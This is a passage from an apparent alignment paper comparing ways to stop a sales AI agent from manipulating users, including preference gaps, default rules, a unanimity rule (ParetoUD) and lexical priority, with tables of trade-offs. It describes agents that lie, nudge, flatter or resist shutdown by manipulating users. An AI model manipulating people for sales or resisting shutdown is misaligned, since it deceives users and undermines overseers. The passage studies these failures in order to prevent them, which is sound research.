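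An agent that always chooses the default does so reliably, so by Thornley's definition it prefers the default. A tester could still find the gap in its preferences by making the other act the default and checking whether the agent switches to it.

Another option is a committee of utility functions with no limit on c, the value a member puts on the user ending up in C, and with Inform as the default. Persuade's advantage is 5.4 + 0.8c, so the members disagree and the agent keeps to Inform. This works without the costly-shift condition, and the agent's preferences can still satisfy Independence. The agent also informs when each act makes a different class certain, and it avoids a flattering sentence that takes no extra resources, as long as the plain sentence is the default. The pushy pitch raises the chance of C from 0.01 to 0.99, so the members disagree about it and the agent turns it down,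 whereas a neutral agent always chooses it.

Unfortunately, this rule also excludes many other actions. Suppose a clearer description would sell one more unit in each class than Inform does, and would raise the chance of C from 0.1 to 0.11. Its advantage over Inform is 1.08 + 0.01c, which is negative for every member with c below −108. Nearly everything a seller does, even answering an email, slightly affects what customers come to want, so an agent with this rule would hardly ever depart from its default.

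The designer could limit the committee again, so that c runs only from −k to k. The agent then departs from the default only when

extra expected sales > k × change in the chance of C

where the change counts as positive in either direction. In effect, k is a price on altering the odds.

| Act | Extra expected sales | Change in chance of C | k needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 5.4 | 0.8 | 6.75 |
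| Pushy pitch | 8.84 | 0.98 | about 9.0 |
| Persuade, ten users at once | 54 | 0.8 | 67.5 |
| Clearer description | 1.08 | 0.01 | 108 |

With k at 80, the agent would accept the clearer description and refuse the rest. But it would also accept a campaign aimed at twenty users at once, which is a familiar problem with local gaps. The default rule makes a gap of a given width more effective, because the agent reliably keeps to Inform where it would otherwise have chosen at random, but the rule doesn't make the width easier to choose.

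The rule also doesn't deal with timing. In the review example, the 44.4% commitment raises expected sales by 0.5 without changing the overall chance of C. The terms in c cancel, so every member of the committee votes for the commitment, no matter how wide the committee is.

The choice of default matters more here than it does for path-specific scores, because the agent will usually carry it out. This helps with teaching, since the health assistant will explain the test results if that is the default. But if a company made Persuade the default, the agent would carry that out instead. The agent is also under more pressure to fill its gaps, because Wentworth and Lorell assume this kind of rule in their pizza argument.

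### Asking every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues propose a related rule that gives the votes to the person's possible selves. The AI may follow a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

expected reward of the policy, by θ ≥ expected reward of inaction, by θ, for every θ

Here θ stands for anything about the person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that no other passing policy beats. One policy beats another if it is at least as good according to every θ and better according to at least one. The combined objective is called ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".

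The committee in the gap model votes only on sales and on which class the user ends up in, but a person can also object to how the agent behaves. A user who wants to cancel a subscription will dislike the forty-minute phone call whatever their tastes. A user who doesn't believe the claim about insomnia can object to it on behalf of one who does. So this rule can catch lies and pressure that a gap about preferences misses, if the designer can find out what each version of the user would say.

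The drawback is that a single dissenting self can block any action by the AI. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI trainer could nudge Diana to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. The only policy that passes is to leave her alone. The AI may also be able to create the dissenter, since the rule counts every state of mind that some policy could bring about. If the sales agent could turn a user into someone who hated hearing about products, that possible self could veto honest product descriptions now.

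Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if it allows only inaction, we should ask whether to build the system at all. That seems reasonable for a product whose purpose is to change people. It is less helpful for a general assistant, which the rule might bar from explaining test results because one possible version of the user would rather not know.

Unanimity doesn't guarantee that the influence is legitimate, either. Another of their examples concerns a man who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The AI can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. By their calculations, an AI following ParetoUD would frighten him into aiming for three units, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. Every version of him rates the outcome at least as highly as inaction, but they mark this result as hard to assess.

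A designer could use the rule as a filter and let the sales agent maximise sales among the acts that pass. The agent could also have preference gaps about shutdown. But it would need to predict the verdicts of people who don't exist yet, and the designer would have to check those predictions.

### Putting a rule against manipulation first

The most direct remedy is to make the agent averse to manipulation. But a finite aversion, like a local gap, won't stop the agent from manipulating people when enough sales are at stake.

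Benavoli and colleagues find the same weakness when an agent gets a fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction. The bonus has to outweigh everything the agent could gain by disobeying, which grows with the number of tasks it has to do. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless, because the total would be infinite whether it did its task well or badly. They therefore recommend lexical priority, where the agent first compares acts by whether they obey the instruction and considers its task only to break ties. Such preferences are "non-Archimedean", meaning that no number of small gains on the task can add up to the value of obeying.

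They don't discuss the sales agent, but in its case the rule would first compare options by whether the agent manipulates anyone. Persuade would then lose to Inform, however much a changed user buys. The quick change, the craving, the lie, the phone call, manipulation timed to the news, and flattery that has no downside for the agent would also lose, so long as each falls under the rule's definition of manipulation. No preference gap prevents manipulation nearly as well, but this rule requires the designer to define manipulation first.

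A strict priority on not misleading people also has trouble with uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues note that a strict rule against killing might forbid a robot to drive, because any journey could end in a fatal accident. Similarly, any description of a product might mislead somebody, so an agent that first compares acts by their chance of misleading people will say nothing, whatever the effect on sales. The designer could have it ignore chances below 1%, but after a hundred conversations with a 0.9% chance each, the chance that it has misled at least one user is about 60%.

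They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is fairly clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. They consider vaguer rules much harder, though not impossible if a similar fallback can bring the system to a safe state. It is hard to think of such a fallback for a user whose tastes have already changed.

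The rule's scope also matters. If it covered manipulation by anyone, not only by the agent, the agent would give up any number of sales to stop a rival from flattering one customer.

### What an aversion has to do, with and without gaps

Giving a rule absolute priority doesn't help the agent recognise what falls under it. Thornley gives four reasons why training an agent to be averse to resisting shutdown might fail. The designers might reward the wrong things, the agent might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, we can't yet check which lesson it has learned, and it might start working against its designers partway through training. All four problems are worse when the target is complicated, and this target is complicated because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it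 avoids shutdown by satisfying its user.

To be averse to manipulation, an agent has to learn exactly that distinction. Training could fail to teach it, as happened with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, which replaced its false claims with nudges. An agent that learned an aversion only to false claims, and gave it lexical priority, would refuse to make them however much they would help its goals, but would still nudge people whenever that helped.

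Thornley treats full alignment and a reliable aversion as the first two lines of defence, and gaps as a third. These defences can also support each other. The next table shows, in sales, how strong an aversion has to be before the agent prefers Inform. The neutral agent follows Neutrality+ with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and its classes record only the user's final preferences.

| Manipulative act | Expected-sales maximiser | Neutral agent |
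|---|---|---|
| Persuade | more than 5.4 | none needed |
| Persuade, ten users at once | more than 54 | none needed |
| Free change of phrasing that raises the chance of C from 0.1 to 0.9 | more than 6.4 | any at all |
| Changing the user on day 1 instead of day 9 | more than 23.4 | more than 1.0 |
| False claim about insomnia, with the chance of C still 0.1 | more than 2.9 | more than 2.9 |

In the first four rows, the gap means the agent needs only a weak aversion rather than a strong one, and a weak aversion is probably easier to train. In the third and fourth rows, though, the agent must still recognise the act as manipulation. In the last row the gap doesn't help, so the agent's honesty depends entirely on the aversion.
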